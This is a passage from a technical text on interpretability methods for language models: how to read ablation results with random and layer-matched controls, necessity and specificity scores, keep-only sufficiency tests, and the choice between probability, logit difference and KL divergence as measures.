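Removing enough of a network will damage almost any behaviour, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied attention heads that became active when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reason step by step. Zeroing about five to ten of these heads lowered its score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. They treat this as evidence that the heads support reasoning. But zeroing a group of heads chosen for trivia questions lowered the same score to zero, and in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These results don't show that the reasoning heads are especially important for competition maths.

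The usual control is to zero the same number of components chosen at random. Korznikov and colleagues did this for the eleven neurons behind "eat". The model kept 20% of its original probability with those eleven at zero, and 99.8% with eleven random neurons at zero. But the control was very weak, because the gate in their model keeps nearly all neurons at zero, so eleven chosen at random will usually be at zero already. A fairer control would have chosen from the neurons that were firing.

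*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does something close to this for features involved in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Its random sets match the chosen features in number and in how often and how strongly they fire. In every case, zeroing the chosen features reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set did on average over 20 draws. Zeroing the chosen features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the autoencoder.

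A component's layer can matter as much as its activity. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a study of models with about a billion parameters, reports that removing any five heads from the first layer does serious damage. If a top-ranked set sits mostly in that layer and the random control heads come from all over the network, the set will look important merely because of where it is. Drawing the control heads from the same layers as the top-ranked set removes this advantage.

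One random draw is not enough either. In one of that study's comparisons, ten draws of random heads changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so a single draw could easily have suggested an effect. The study summarises this comparison as a 34 to 1 ratio between the effects of the chosen heads and the random ones. The difference in percentage points is a safer figure, because the average effect of the random heads is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio.

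Huang compared zeroing the five top heads with zeroing each of 1,000 random sets of heads and another 1,000 sets matched by layer. On held-out prompts, zeroing the top heads did more damage than zeroing nearly any of these sets (p = 0.001). This result is convincing for the copying task because Huang chose the heads on separate prompts and controlled for their layers.

### Necessity with the control subtracted

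Li and Subramani build the control into their definition of necessity. For a set of components S, they draw a random set R from the rest of the model, with the same number of components of each type, and compute

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R\ \text{ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(S\ \text{ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

where acc is accuracy on the task. Suppose the intact model is always right, zeroing S leaves an accuracy of 20%, and zeroing R leaves 70%. The formula of Barez and colleagues, which has no control, gives a necessity of 0.8. This one gives 0.5, because removing any 30 points' worth of capacity would have been expected to do some of the damage.

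Matching by type matters because an MLP block has a much larger effect than a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of all heads and MLP blocks combined, but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set that ignored type would consist almost entirely of heads, so removing it would do much less harm.

Sometimes no control can match the circuit in both size and type. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits found with EAP-IG consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and often include more than 20 of the model's 26, so too few blocks remain to build a matching control. If attention heads fill the gap, zeroing the control does less damage than zeroing a true match would, and the necessity score comes out too high.

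### Necessary for this task or for every task

Removing a component can do more damage than removing random ones even when the component has no specific role in the behaviour under study. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons can severely damage a model with billions of parameters. In tests on three 70-billion-parameter models, scores fell to zero in mathematics, programming, factual questions and several other areas. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes similar "keystone neurons" and finds that disabling random neurons from the same kinds of module does far less damage. Such neurons would pass a removal test with a random control for naming capital cities, and for practically any other behaviour.

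To catch these cases, Li and Subramani compared tasks with one another. Their six tasks included addition, evaluating logical expressions and answering science questions. For each task, they measured how much accuracy it lost when they zeroed its own circuit, and subtracted the average loss when they zeroed the circuits of the other five. They call the result the specificity gap. If A is the task, B runs over the other tasks, and the loss on A from zeroing B's circuit is Δ with A below and B above, the gap is

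$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that another task's circuit is just as damaging to remove. These are the averages over five models and six tasks:

| Components | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
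| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row is the most relevant to reading published removal results, because its circuits had the highest necessity of all but almost no specificity. Removing any of them harmed the other tasks about as much as its own, so a researcher who measured only necessity would have mistakenly reported an addition circuit, a logic circuit and so on. The conclusions held when activations were replaced with their averages instead of zeros.

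This is because the circuits were largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The components unique to one task's circuit usually weren't specialised either, since removing them tended to harm the other tasks at least as much. Addition was the exception, as zeroing the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

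Neurons did much better, though the circuits were not small. In Gemma-2-2B they averaged about 2,200 neurons, and removing other tasks' circuits still did noticeable harm. Neurons are still the better unit to remove when testing a claim about one particular behaviour, provided the researcher has also measured the effect on other behaviours.

### How many removals it takes to change the answer

Oskin plotted a removal curve that counts changed predictions instead of lost probability. For each of a set of fairly confident predictions by the GPT-2-style model, Oskin zeroed the components with the largest signed contributions at the position of the prediction and checked whether the model's top token stayed the same. By the time the top 128 components were zeroed, nearly every prediction had changed. Zeroing the same number of random components changed at most 5% of predictions at any point on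 the curve. For predictions that changed when top components were zeroed, the median number needed was 13.

Since 128 components are less than 0.3% of the model's 46,080, this is strong evidence that each prediction depends on a small part of the network. However, the random sets were not matched to the top components by layer, type or activation, and a random component contributes almost nothing to most predictions. The curve therefore does not show how the top components compare with equally active ones, or whether they matter more to this prediction than to other predictions.

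### What each outcome supports

If zeroing the top components causes a much larger drop than zeroing matched random sets, the researcher can conclude that the top components, as a whole, were necessary for the model to give the target its usual probability on these prompts. If the drop is also larger than when other tasks' components are zeroed, the set is specific to the task, at least among the tasks compared. The result does not show that the set stores the relevant information or that it could produce the behaviour alone.

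When the drop is no larger than the control's, the model did not need the set, though it may still have used it, as with A in the OR circuit. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise AI-written text from the activations of 9,216 neurons in BERT, then removed the 53 to 92 neurons chosen by a selection procedure, using average activations instead of zeros. For text from five of six generators, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons. The study's explanation is that thousands of the remaining neurons carried the same information. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern on some of their other prompts, where a small circuit could reproduce the prediction but removing it left much of the target's probability in place.

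A null result can also occur because the model could barely do the task in the first place. On the logic task, Gemma-2-2B scored 51% when guessing would give about 50%, so no removal could have lowered its accuracy by much. The researcher may also have removed the wrong set of features. Li and Subramani had models complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 256 features that recurred across at least half of these prompts left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

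## Zeroing everything but the top components: the keep-only test

A keep-only test follows the steps of a removal test but zeroes the other side of the ranking. The researcher leaves the top k components, Sₖ, running, sets every other candidate component to zero, and lets the components in Sₖ recompute their activations from whatever input still reaches them. If p(Sₖ) is the target's probability in that run, the result is again a curve against k:

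$$\Delta_{\text{keep}}(k) = p(M) - p(S_k)$$

As with the sufficiency score for input words, a small difference is the good result.

The model recomputes a kept neuron's activation during the ablated run, so it can differ from its value in the intact run. If every head and neuron is a candidate for zeroing, the neuron's input is a residual stream containing only the token's initial vector and what the other kept components have added. A neuron that normally fires because of an earlier head may stop firing when the researcher zeroes that head.

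The keep-only test also disturbs the model far more than a removal test does. Keeping only eight of the 46,080 components in the GPT-2-style model that Oskin studied means zeroing 46,072, compared with eight in the removal test.

### What the scores hide

Researchers usually report a score instead of the raw difference. Two are common:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p(S_k)}{p(M)} \qquad\qquad \text{normalised score} = \frac{m(S_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

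Here m is any measure of the behaviour, such as a probability or the difference between two logits, and m(∅) is the floor, its value when the researcher zeroes every candidate. Arora and colleagues use the normalised form for both the keep-only test and the removal test. For the removal test, they replace the kept set with the model without the circuit, so the ideal score is 0 instead of 1.

The ratio doesn't account for the probability the target still gets when nothing is kept. Suppose the intact model gives the target a probability of 0.90 and the kept set gives it 0.81, for a ratio of 0.9. If the probability with nothing kept is 0.01, the normalised score is also about 0.9, and the kept set accounts for nearly all of the 0.81. If the probability with nothing kept is 0.72, the normalised score is only 0.5, because parts of the model that the researcher never switched off supplied most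 of the 0.81. The ratio also doesn't show how probable the target was in the intact model, since a fall from 0.010 to 0.009 gives 0.9 as well. It can exceed 1 if the zeroed components were, on balance, lowering the target's probability.

The normalised score doesn't show how far apart the intact model and the floor are. With an intact probability of 0.90 and a floor of 0.88, a kept set that gives 0.89 scores 0.5 and one that gives 0.87 scores −0.5, although all four probabilities are nearly the same. Arora and colleagues average the score's numerator and denominator over prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with a wide gap more influence than prompts with a narrow one. Readers can check for both problems if they have the intact value and the floor as well as the score.

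Either score also depends on what counts as the intact model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two mostly zero matrices and treat the values passed between them as components. They score a kept set against the model with this approximation already in place. They therefore compare two methods only when the modified models' average losses on ordinary text, before any ablation, are within 0.001 of each other. Otherwise a kept set could score highly by reproducing a model that had already lost part of the behaviour. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders when the decoder's output replaces the original activations.

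### Three prompts tested in both directions

The eleven neurons behind "eat" form the circuit for one of sixteen prompts. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a circuit for each prompt and reported two ratios, one for keeping only the circuit and one for removing it. Multiplying each ratio by the intact probability gives the probability after ablation, and subtracting that from the intact probability gives the probability difference. The table shows these differences for "eat", for "mirror" (after "She brushed her hair and looked in the") and for "cry" (after "The baby dropped her toy and started to").

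| Target | Intact probability | Neurons in the circuit | Difference when only the circuit is kept | Difference when the circuit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 0.983 | 11 | 0.043 | 0.788 |
| mirror | 0.999 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.095 |
| cry | 0.838 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.830 |

All three circuits pass the keep-only test. Removing the circuit for "cry" nearly eliminates the prediction, and removing the one for "eat" has a smaller but still large effect. But the model still gives "mirror" a probability of about 0.90 without the three neurons in its circuit. The keep-only results don't reveal this difference, because a circuit can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary.

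Korznikov and colleagues attribute results like the one for "mirror" to redundant pathways that support the same word. With only a larger circuit of 20 neurons kept, the model matched its intact probability for "mirror", but with those 20 removed, it still retained 62% of that probability. Removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never brought that figure down to 20%.

Another possible explanation is that the attention heads, which the researchers did not zero, already made "mirror" very likely with every neuron at zero. If so, almost any three neurons that did no harm would pass the keep-only test, since the researchers' ratio does not subtract this baseline probability. Removing those neurons would also change little. Measuring the probability with no neurons kept would help to distinguish the two explanations.

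Some of the other results show the opposite pattern and resemble the AND circuit, in that a few neurons are necessary but far from sufficient. For "cry", removing a circuit of three neurons cut the probability to a fifth or less, but the search needed fifteen neurons to preserve 95% of it. For "table", the numbers were four and nineteen.

Circuit size also depends on the pass mark. The search reached 95% on fifteen of the sixteen prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. For "door" it took 49 neurons, although 20 preserved 91%. The last prompt, with the target "paper", was at 94% with 20 neurons but never reached 95% within the limit of 50. With a pass mark of 90%, the circuit for "door" would be much smaller and "paper" would pass.

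Korznikov and colleagues chose the neurons by beam search, which keeps several of the best sets found so far and extends each by one neuron at a time. They used the same prompt for the search and the final scores. Running the model with those eleven neurons showed that they suffice on this prompt, but not whether they would produce "eat" after a different sentence about a hungry character. Testing a claim about a whole task requires scoring on new prompts, as in a removal test. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons for verb agreement on 300 pairs of sentences and scored them on 40 others, and Yan and colleagues likewise fixed their rankings on one set of examples and tested them on another.

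### Eight components out of 46,080

Oskin looked for small sets of components that could keep the model's top token unchanged. This is an easier standard than preserving 95% of the probability, because a target that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 still passes if every other token is below 0.2. But Oskin zeroed attention channels as well as neurons, so the kept components could not rely on a full set of working heads at the prediction position.

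The search has three stages:

1. Start with the shortest list of top contributors whose removal changes the prediction.
2. Keep only that set. If the model gives a different token, find the kept component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its level in the intact model, and add the components that supply its input, strongest first, until it contributes as before. Repeat until the original token returns to the top.
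3. Discard the components that the set can most easily do without, and stop when removing any single one would change the token.

Before counting successes, Oskin checked how often the model gave the same token with no components kept at that position, leaving only the current token's initial vector. This happened on 12% of 150 predictions. It could happen after a word like "United", where "States" is a good guess whatever came before. Such predictions can't be credited to any kept set of components. The search would still return a single component for each of them, which would lower the median, so Oskin excluded them.

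For 115 of the remaining predictions, the search found a set that worked, with a median size of eight components. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction, and the same number of top-ranked components did so 7% of the time. The search stops only when it succeeds or runs out of rounds, so its 100% success rate on these 115 is by construction, and the finding is how small the sets are.

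As in Oskin's removal test, random components are a weak control. The floor and the top-ranked sets are harder comparisons.

Oskin also tested whether the sets produce their original token regardless of context. Each set was kept at a position in a different text, where the intact model predicts another token. The ablated model produced the original token only 7% of the time, and in 89% of cases it produced neither that token nor the intact model's prediction. The sets therefore depend on their context, but they are also too specialised to work in a different one.

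Because of the third stage, every component in these sets is necessary to the stripped-down model, and removing any one changes its answer. The intact model may give the same answer without that component, since it still has thousands of others. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so eight is an upper estimate of the minimum number of components needed. It also checks every step against the known answer, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but doesn't provide a way to predict its members.

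The median excludes predictions on which the search failed to restore the original token, even with sets averaging 489 components. These failures are evidence that adding components does not automatically satisfy the test, but they also suggest that the hard predictions need larger sets or a better search. The GPT-2-style model has too few failures for the exclusion to matter much. Oskin repeated the search on twelve models by other developers, finding median sizes from two to sixteen, and the exclusion matters more for some of these. Qwen2.5 7B has a median of two, but the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions. If the 28 failures all need larger sets than the successes did, the median for the full sample would be among the largest sets the search found.

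### Why the top-ranked components fail alone

The eight components that contribute most to the target's logit in the intact model almost never reproduce the prediction by themselves. They fail because the keep-only test zeroes most of the components that supply their inputs. The ranking doesn't account for this dependence, since it takes each component's activation in the intact model as given.

Oskin measured this dependence by removing the eight strongest sources of a neuron's input from an otherwise intact model. The neuron's activation fell to 34% of its normal value. Removing eight random components from the same earlier part of the network left the activation unchanged. In a keep-only test, a neuron loses every source outside the kept set at once.

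Ranking components by direct contribution makes this worse because it favours late layers, which write most directly to the output. In eleven models by other developers, the last quarter of the layers held between 55% and 93% of the components needed to reach 90% of the target's total contribution. Keeping only the top few components therefore tends to remove the early steps of the computation and leave the late ones.

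One of Oskin's examples shows what the missing components do. The text ends "When everything is going well then you just", and the model predicts "have". Keeping eighteen components, seven of them attention channels, was enough to preserve the prediction. One chain within the set runs from an attention channel in layer 1, through a neuron in layer 10, to a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other token. The word "have" is not among the 999 tokens that the layer 1 channel promotes most, and the channel contributes through what it supplies to later components.

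Keeping only the top-ranked components can preserve a behaviour when the ranking and the test are different. Arora and colleagues reproduced verb agreement with roughly 200 neurons, chosen only for their high scores. Their gradient-based scores include a neuron's effects through later neurons, so the ranking can select the early parts of a chain. They overwrote only neurons, so the attention heads could still carry information. Their measure compared two forms of a verb, so the kept neurons did not have to make the correct form more likely than every other word in the vocabulary. Their main experiments replaced activations with averages, but their conclusions about which components and rankings work best also held with zeros.

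In some experiments, ablating other components cannot remove a kept component's input. When Yan and colleagues replace a single weight matrix, all their candidate components operate in parallel within it and receive the same input vector, so setting one to its average does not change what another receives. A high score here shows that a few components can replace one matrix while the rest of the network runs normally. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a few components across the whole network can produce the behaviour.

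### More than one set will do

For many predictions, the model contains at least two different sets of components that can each produce the answer, so a sufficient set isn't necessarily "the circuit" for the behaviour. Oskin tested how far the result depended on the starting point by running the search again from random components. The new search succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% before, and found sets of the same median size. But when both searches succeeded, the two sets had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.31, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. The average overlap is still far above the 0.0004 expected of random sets, so some components do recur.

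The same thing happens with circuits made of connections between components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. If a prompt contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D next. They built prompts from tokens that ranged from rare to common, and searched for circuits by removing connections whose loss had little effect. Over repeated runs they collected 75 circuits.

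The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism, because connections found only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job.

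A null result like this is informative only if the test can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure correctly found a difference in them. The copying result therefore probably reflects the models rather than a failure of the method, although the method could still miss specialisation among features inside a single component.

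Their study also shows that a circuit's score can depend heavily on which connections a researcher keeps. A circuit made of connections specifies which later components can receive a given head's output. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search discarded. For some circuits, this raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A high score on this looser test is evidence about the components with all their outgoing connections, which may form a much larger circuit than the one selected.

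### Whether keeping more helps

A low keep-only score can mean that the kept set is wrong, or that almost any set would fail the test. To tell which, a researcher can enlarge the kept set and see whether the behaviour returns. Going from no components kept to 2,048 raised the share of preserved predictions by 63 percentage points in the GPT-2-style model and by 93 points in GPT-2 itself. Those ranges are wide enough to distinguish good sets from bad ones. Oskin also found a model in which the share hardly rose, and treats keep-only scores from such a model as uninformative.

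Keeping more components does not always preserve more predictions. Oskin traced the inputs of each prediction backwards through the network and kept progressively more of the resulting graph. In Llama-3.2 1B, as the kept graph grew from 154 components to 1,724, the share of preserved predictions was 12% at the first two sizes, 0% at the third and 38% at the last. The share dipped at some point in three of the four models compared.

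Oskin argues that a set of components which truly produced the prediction could not do worse when enlarged, and attributes the dips to the unnatural state of a model with almost everything set to zero. That is probably part of the cause, but a larger set can also do worse because the added components favour a rival token. Either way, a result at a single value of k can mislead. A curve over many values shows whether a success is stable or happens to fall on a peak.

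### How many predictions the comparison needs

Top-ranked components may fail because they have lost their inputs, so before turning to the search, Oskin tried keeping the inputs too. Starting with the components behind 90% of a prediction, Oskin added the sources of 90% of each neuron's input, then the sources of those sources, until there was nothing new to add. In a first test on 28 predictions, the traced sets contained 147 components. Keeping only these seemed to work better than keeping the same number of top-ranked components, preserving 54% of the predictions instead of 32%.

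With 150 predictions, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Traced sets | Same number of top-ranked components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 28 predictions | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-2-style model, 150 predictions | 60% | 65% |
| Variant with a different activation function, 150 predictions | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-2, 150 predictions | 65% | 87% |

Oskin gives the 95% margin of error for a single percentage near one half as ±19 points with 28 predictions and ±8 with 150. The margin for a difference between two percentages is wider. If the two results are independent, it is about ±25 points for the first comparison, so the apparent 22-point advantage is not distinguishable from zero. The 5-point reversal in the second row is also within its margin of about ±11 points. Only the last two rows give clear evidence that the top-ranked sets do better.

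Both kinds of set are tested on the same predictions, so a paired comparison makes better use of the data. It counts the predictions that only the traced set preserves and those that only the top-ranked set preserves, and ignores those that both or neither preserve.

The larger sample also shows that, although lost inputs explain why the top eight components fail, restoring every input is a poor use of a fixed number of components. Many of the traced sources feed the computation but write little towards the target themselves, and each takes a place that another direct contributor could have filled. Oskin's search does better with far fewer components because it restores an input only when a kept component needs it, then removes any component the prediction doesn't need.

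## Reading a change in output probability

The probability difference is easy to interpret because it lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the model's output would change. When Korznikov and colleagues removed the eleven neurons behind "eat", the word's probability fell from 0.98 to about 0.20. A model that samples its next word from these probabilities would write "eat" about 20 times in 100 instead of 98.

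The probability difference is much less reliable as a measure of how much a component contributes. Components add to logits, and the same change in a logit can change the probability a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the starting probability.

### From logits to probability

Let z be the target's logit and R the sum of e^{zⱼ} over all the other tokens, so that p = e^z/(e^z + R). If the other logits stay fixed, differentiating gives

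$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^z R}{(e^z + R)^2} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad dp = p(1-p)\,dz$$

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It is about 0.02 at p = 0.98 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The same small change in the logit therefore changes the probability more than ten times as much when p starts at 0.5 as when it starts at 0.98.

This formula holds only for small changes. For larger ones, the softmax has to be worked out before and after the ablation. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one component contributes 2 logits to the target's lead over its rival. Removing that component has these effects:

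| Lead before | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| −4 | −6 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The component does the same thing in all three cases, but removing it lowers the output probability by about 4 percentage points in the first, 46 in the second and under 2 in the third.

### Saturation

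When the target's probability is close to 1, even a large fall in its logit barely shows. This effect, known as saturation, can make an important component look minor. Converting probabilities to log-odds gets round it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z - \log R$$

With the other logits fixed, removing a component worth 2 logits lowers the log-odds by exactly 2 from any starting point.

For two of the circuits that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the effects of removal differ much less in log-odds than in probability. Removing the eleven neurons for "eat" lowered its probability by 0.788, while removing the three for "mirror" lowered its probability by only 0.095. In log-odds, the falls are about 5.5 and 4.7. (The intact probability of "mirror", 0.999, is rounded, so the second fall could be anywhere from 4.3 to 5.4.) The three neurons therefore supply much of the log-odds in favour of "mirror",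 but the intact log-odds were so high that the model still predicted the word without them.

### Components that push against the answer

The probability difference can miss components that lower the target's logit. If the target's probability is 0.98, removing such a component can raise it by at most 0.02. In the two-token case, removing a component that adds 2 logits to the target lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.87, while removing one that subtracts 2 logits raises it only to 0.997.

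Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a corresponding problem at probabilities near 0. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Wang and others had already found two attention heads, called negative name movers, that hurt the model's performance on this task. The heads are labelled 10.7 and 11.10, with the layer number first and the head number second.

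Zhang and Nanda restored activations rather than removing them. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary" replaced the second "John", and pasted in one head's activations from the original prompt. They measured how much this changed the probability of the original answer, "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which meant an effect of −0.027 or lower for a negative head.

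But the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, although this was almost three-quarters of the largest possible fall. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both.

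Zhang and Nanda generally recommend against using probability because it can miss negative components. In a removal test, this risk is greatest when the intact model's probability for the target is already near 1, which leaves little room for an increase. At a starting probability of 0.5, the value has plenty of room to rise or fall, so the objection is much weaker.

### The alternatives

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the main alternatives except margin. In the table, t is the target, r is a named rival, and p and q are the probabilities from the intact and ablated models, respectively. KL divergence compares the two runs directly. For the other measures, the researcher computes a value for each run and takes the difference.

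| Measure | Formula | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log pₜ | barely moves when pₜ is near 1 |
| Logit difference | zₜ − zᵣ | can rise when damage flattens the output |
| Margin | zₜ − the largest other logit | the rival can change between runs |
| KL divergence | Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) | counts irrelevant changes and gives no direction |
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which t has the largest logit | misses changes that leave the top token the same |

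A change in log-probability reflects the relative change in probability, so it does not vanish when the target starts out unlikely. In the two-token example, the log-probability falls by 0.04 from a lead of 5, by 1.00 from a lead of 1, and by 1.98 from a lead of −4. But the change doesn't show whether a component favours "Mary" over "John" or makes both names more likely.

Logit difference measures how much the model favours "Mary" over "John", so it stays the same if a head adds 1 to the logit of every name. Apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation layer, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's direct contribution doesn't depend on what other components add. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

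A logit difference requires a competing answer to subtract. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a model express its confidence as one of ten classes, and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine. This avoids choosing one of the nine arbitrarily, but a mean can hide a single strong competitor, so it helps that the study also reports how often the top token changes.

The margin is the target's logit minus the logit of whichever rival is currently strongest. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) computes it over a fixed set of candidate answers, so its sign shows whether the model chooses correctly among them. The size of a change in margin is harder to interpret. Suppose the target's logit is 5 and two rivals have logits of 4 and 1. If an ablation lowers the first rival's logit to 0, the target's lead over that rival rises from 1 to 5, but the margin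 rises only from 1 to 4 because the second rival is now the strongest.

KL divergence compares the intact and ablated models' output probabilities across the whole vocabulary and doesn't require a correct answer, so it is useful for open-ended text. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) averages it over every token of a response. The paper gives the ablated model the intact model's response, so that an early difference in wording doesn't affect all the later comparisons.

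KL divergence depends on the baseline much as the probability difference does. In the two-token example, it is 0.03, 0.46 and 0.02 for the three starting points. It can also become infinite if the computer rounds a very small probability down to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, encountered this problem with Pythia-160M and left KL results out of their main paper.

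Accuracy depends only on which token comes first. If many components each contribute a little, removing any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged, while a component whose removal happens to change the top token appears responsible for the whole effect. *ProvenAI* (2026), which ablates parts of a model's input instead of its components, proves that if the intact model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half, an ablation that changes the top token must produce a KL divergence of at least 2(½ − ε)². For a top token at 0.9 or more, that minimum is 0.32. The converse doesn't hold, since the divergence can be positive while the top token stays the same.

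### When damage looks like improvement

The main objection to logit difference is that it can improve when the model gets worse overall. Suppose the target token has a logit of 2, a competing token has 6, and 50,000 other tokens have −5 each. The logit difference is −4. If an ablation damages the model so badly that every logit halves, the logit difference becomes −2, an apparent improvement of 2 logits. But the target's probability falls from about 0.01 to less than 0.001, because the other 50,000 tokens now have almost all the probability.

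Heimersheim and Nanda worry most about this in experiments that start from a corrupted prompt, where the model usually favours the wrong answer. In a removal test, it can happen on any prompt that the intact model gets wrong. On prompts the intact model gets right, the same flattening shrinks the target's lead, so general damage looks like evidence that the removed components were necessary for this behaviour.

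Checking the target and rival answers separately shows which one changed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference. If an apparent improvement comes entirely from a fall in the rival's log-probability, the ablation has not made the target more likely.

### When to keep probability

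Probability is a reasonable measure for testing a finished circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which search for important components, from confirmatory ones, which test a proposed set. The choice of measure matters less in confirmatory experiments, because the expected answer is close to yes or no and all the measures should agree. If removing a set of components lowers the target's probability from 0.90 to 0.02, its log-odds fall by about 6, and any sensible measure would show that the removal had an effect. The distortion of the probability scale is a serious problem when ranking components, because ranking requires measuring many small contributions.

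Probability also suits behaviours with many correct answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable, so no single token is the natural target or the natural rival. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, follow earlier work by Hanna and others in adding up the probabilities on each side:

$$\mathrm{PD} = \sum_{y > 32} p(y) - \sum_{y \le 32} p(y)$$

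They use "probability difference" to mean the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers within one run. To score an ablation, a researcher computes this quantity with and without the ablation and subtracts one result from the other. Wu and colleagues also use the term for a comparison within one run, so a reader comparing papers needs to check whether it refers to a difference within a run or between runs.

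Recent papers often choose a measure for each behaviour. Wu and colleagues use logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and summed probabilities otherwise. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses logit difference for most behaviours, summed probabilities for the years task and KL divergence for multiple-choice questions.

Logits can still be used when there are many acceptable answers. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared several measures for sets of animate and inanimate words and chose the difference between the sets' average logits, because the probability-based measure squeezed the values into too narrow a range. But a plain average gives a very unlikely word the same weight as a likely one. The logarithm of the ratio between the sets' summed probabilities can be used instead. It gives likely words more weight, and it equals the logit difference when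 each set has only one token.

### How much the choice matters

The choice of measure can change which part of a model looks important. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject, this ratio was 1.74 with probability, so the last token had the larger effect, but 0.77 with logit difference, so the middle tokens did. When they instead swapped in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. The last token then had the larger effect on both measures, but by a wider margin with probability.

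More recent comparisons are mixed. Khadka ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for ten behaviours, first by their estimated effect on the behaviour's own measure (usually logit difference) and then by their estimated effect on KL divergence. Khadka then counted how many top-ranked connections it took to reach a faithfulness score of 0.9, up to a limit of 3,000. On the years task, both rankings reached 0.9 with 100 connections. On completing Python documentation, the logit-difference ranking reached it with 2,000, while the KL ranking reached only 0.87 at the limit. On naming a country's capital, the KL ranking reached 0.92, while the logit-difference ranking reached only 0.89 within the limit. The failures were narrow, so the results give little reason to prefer either measure for ranking.

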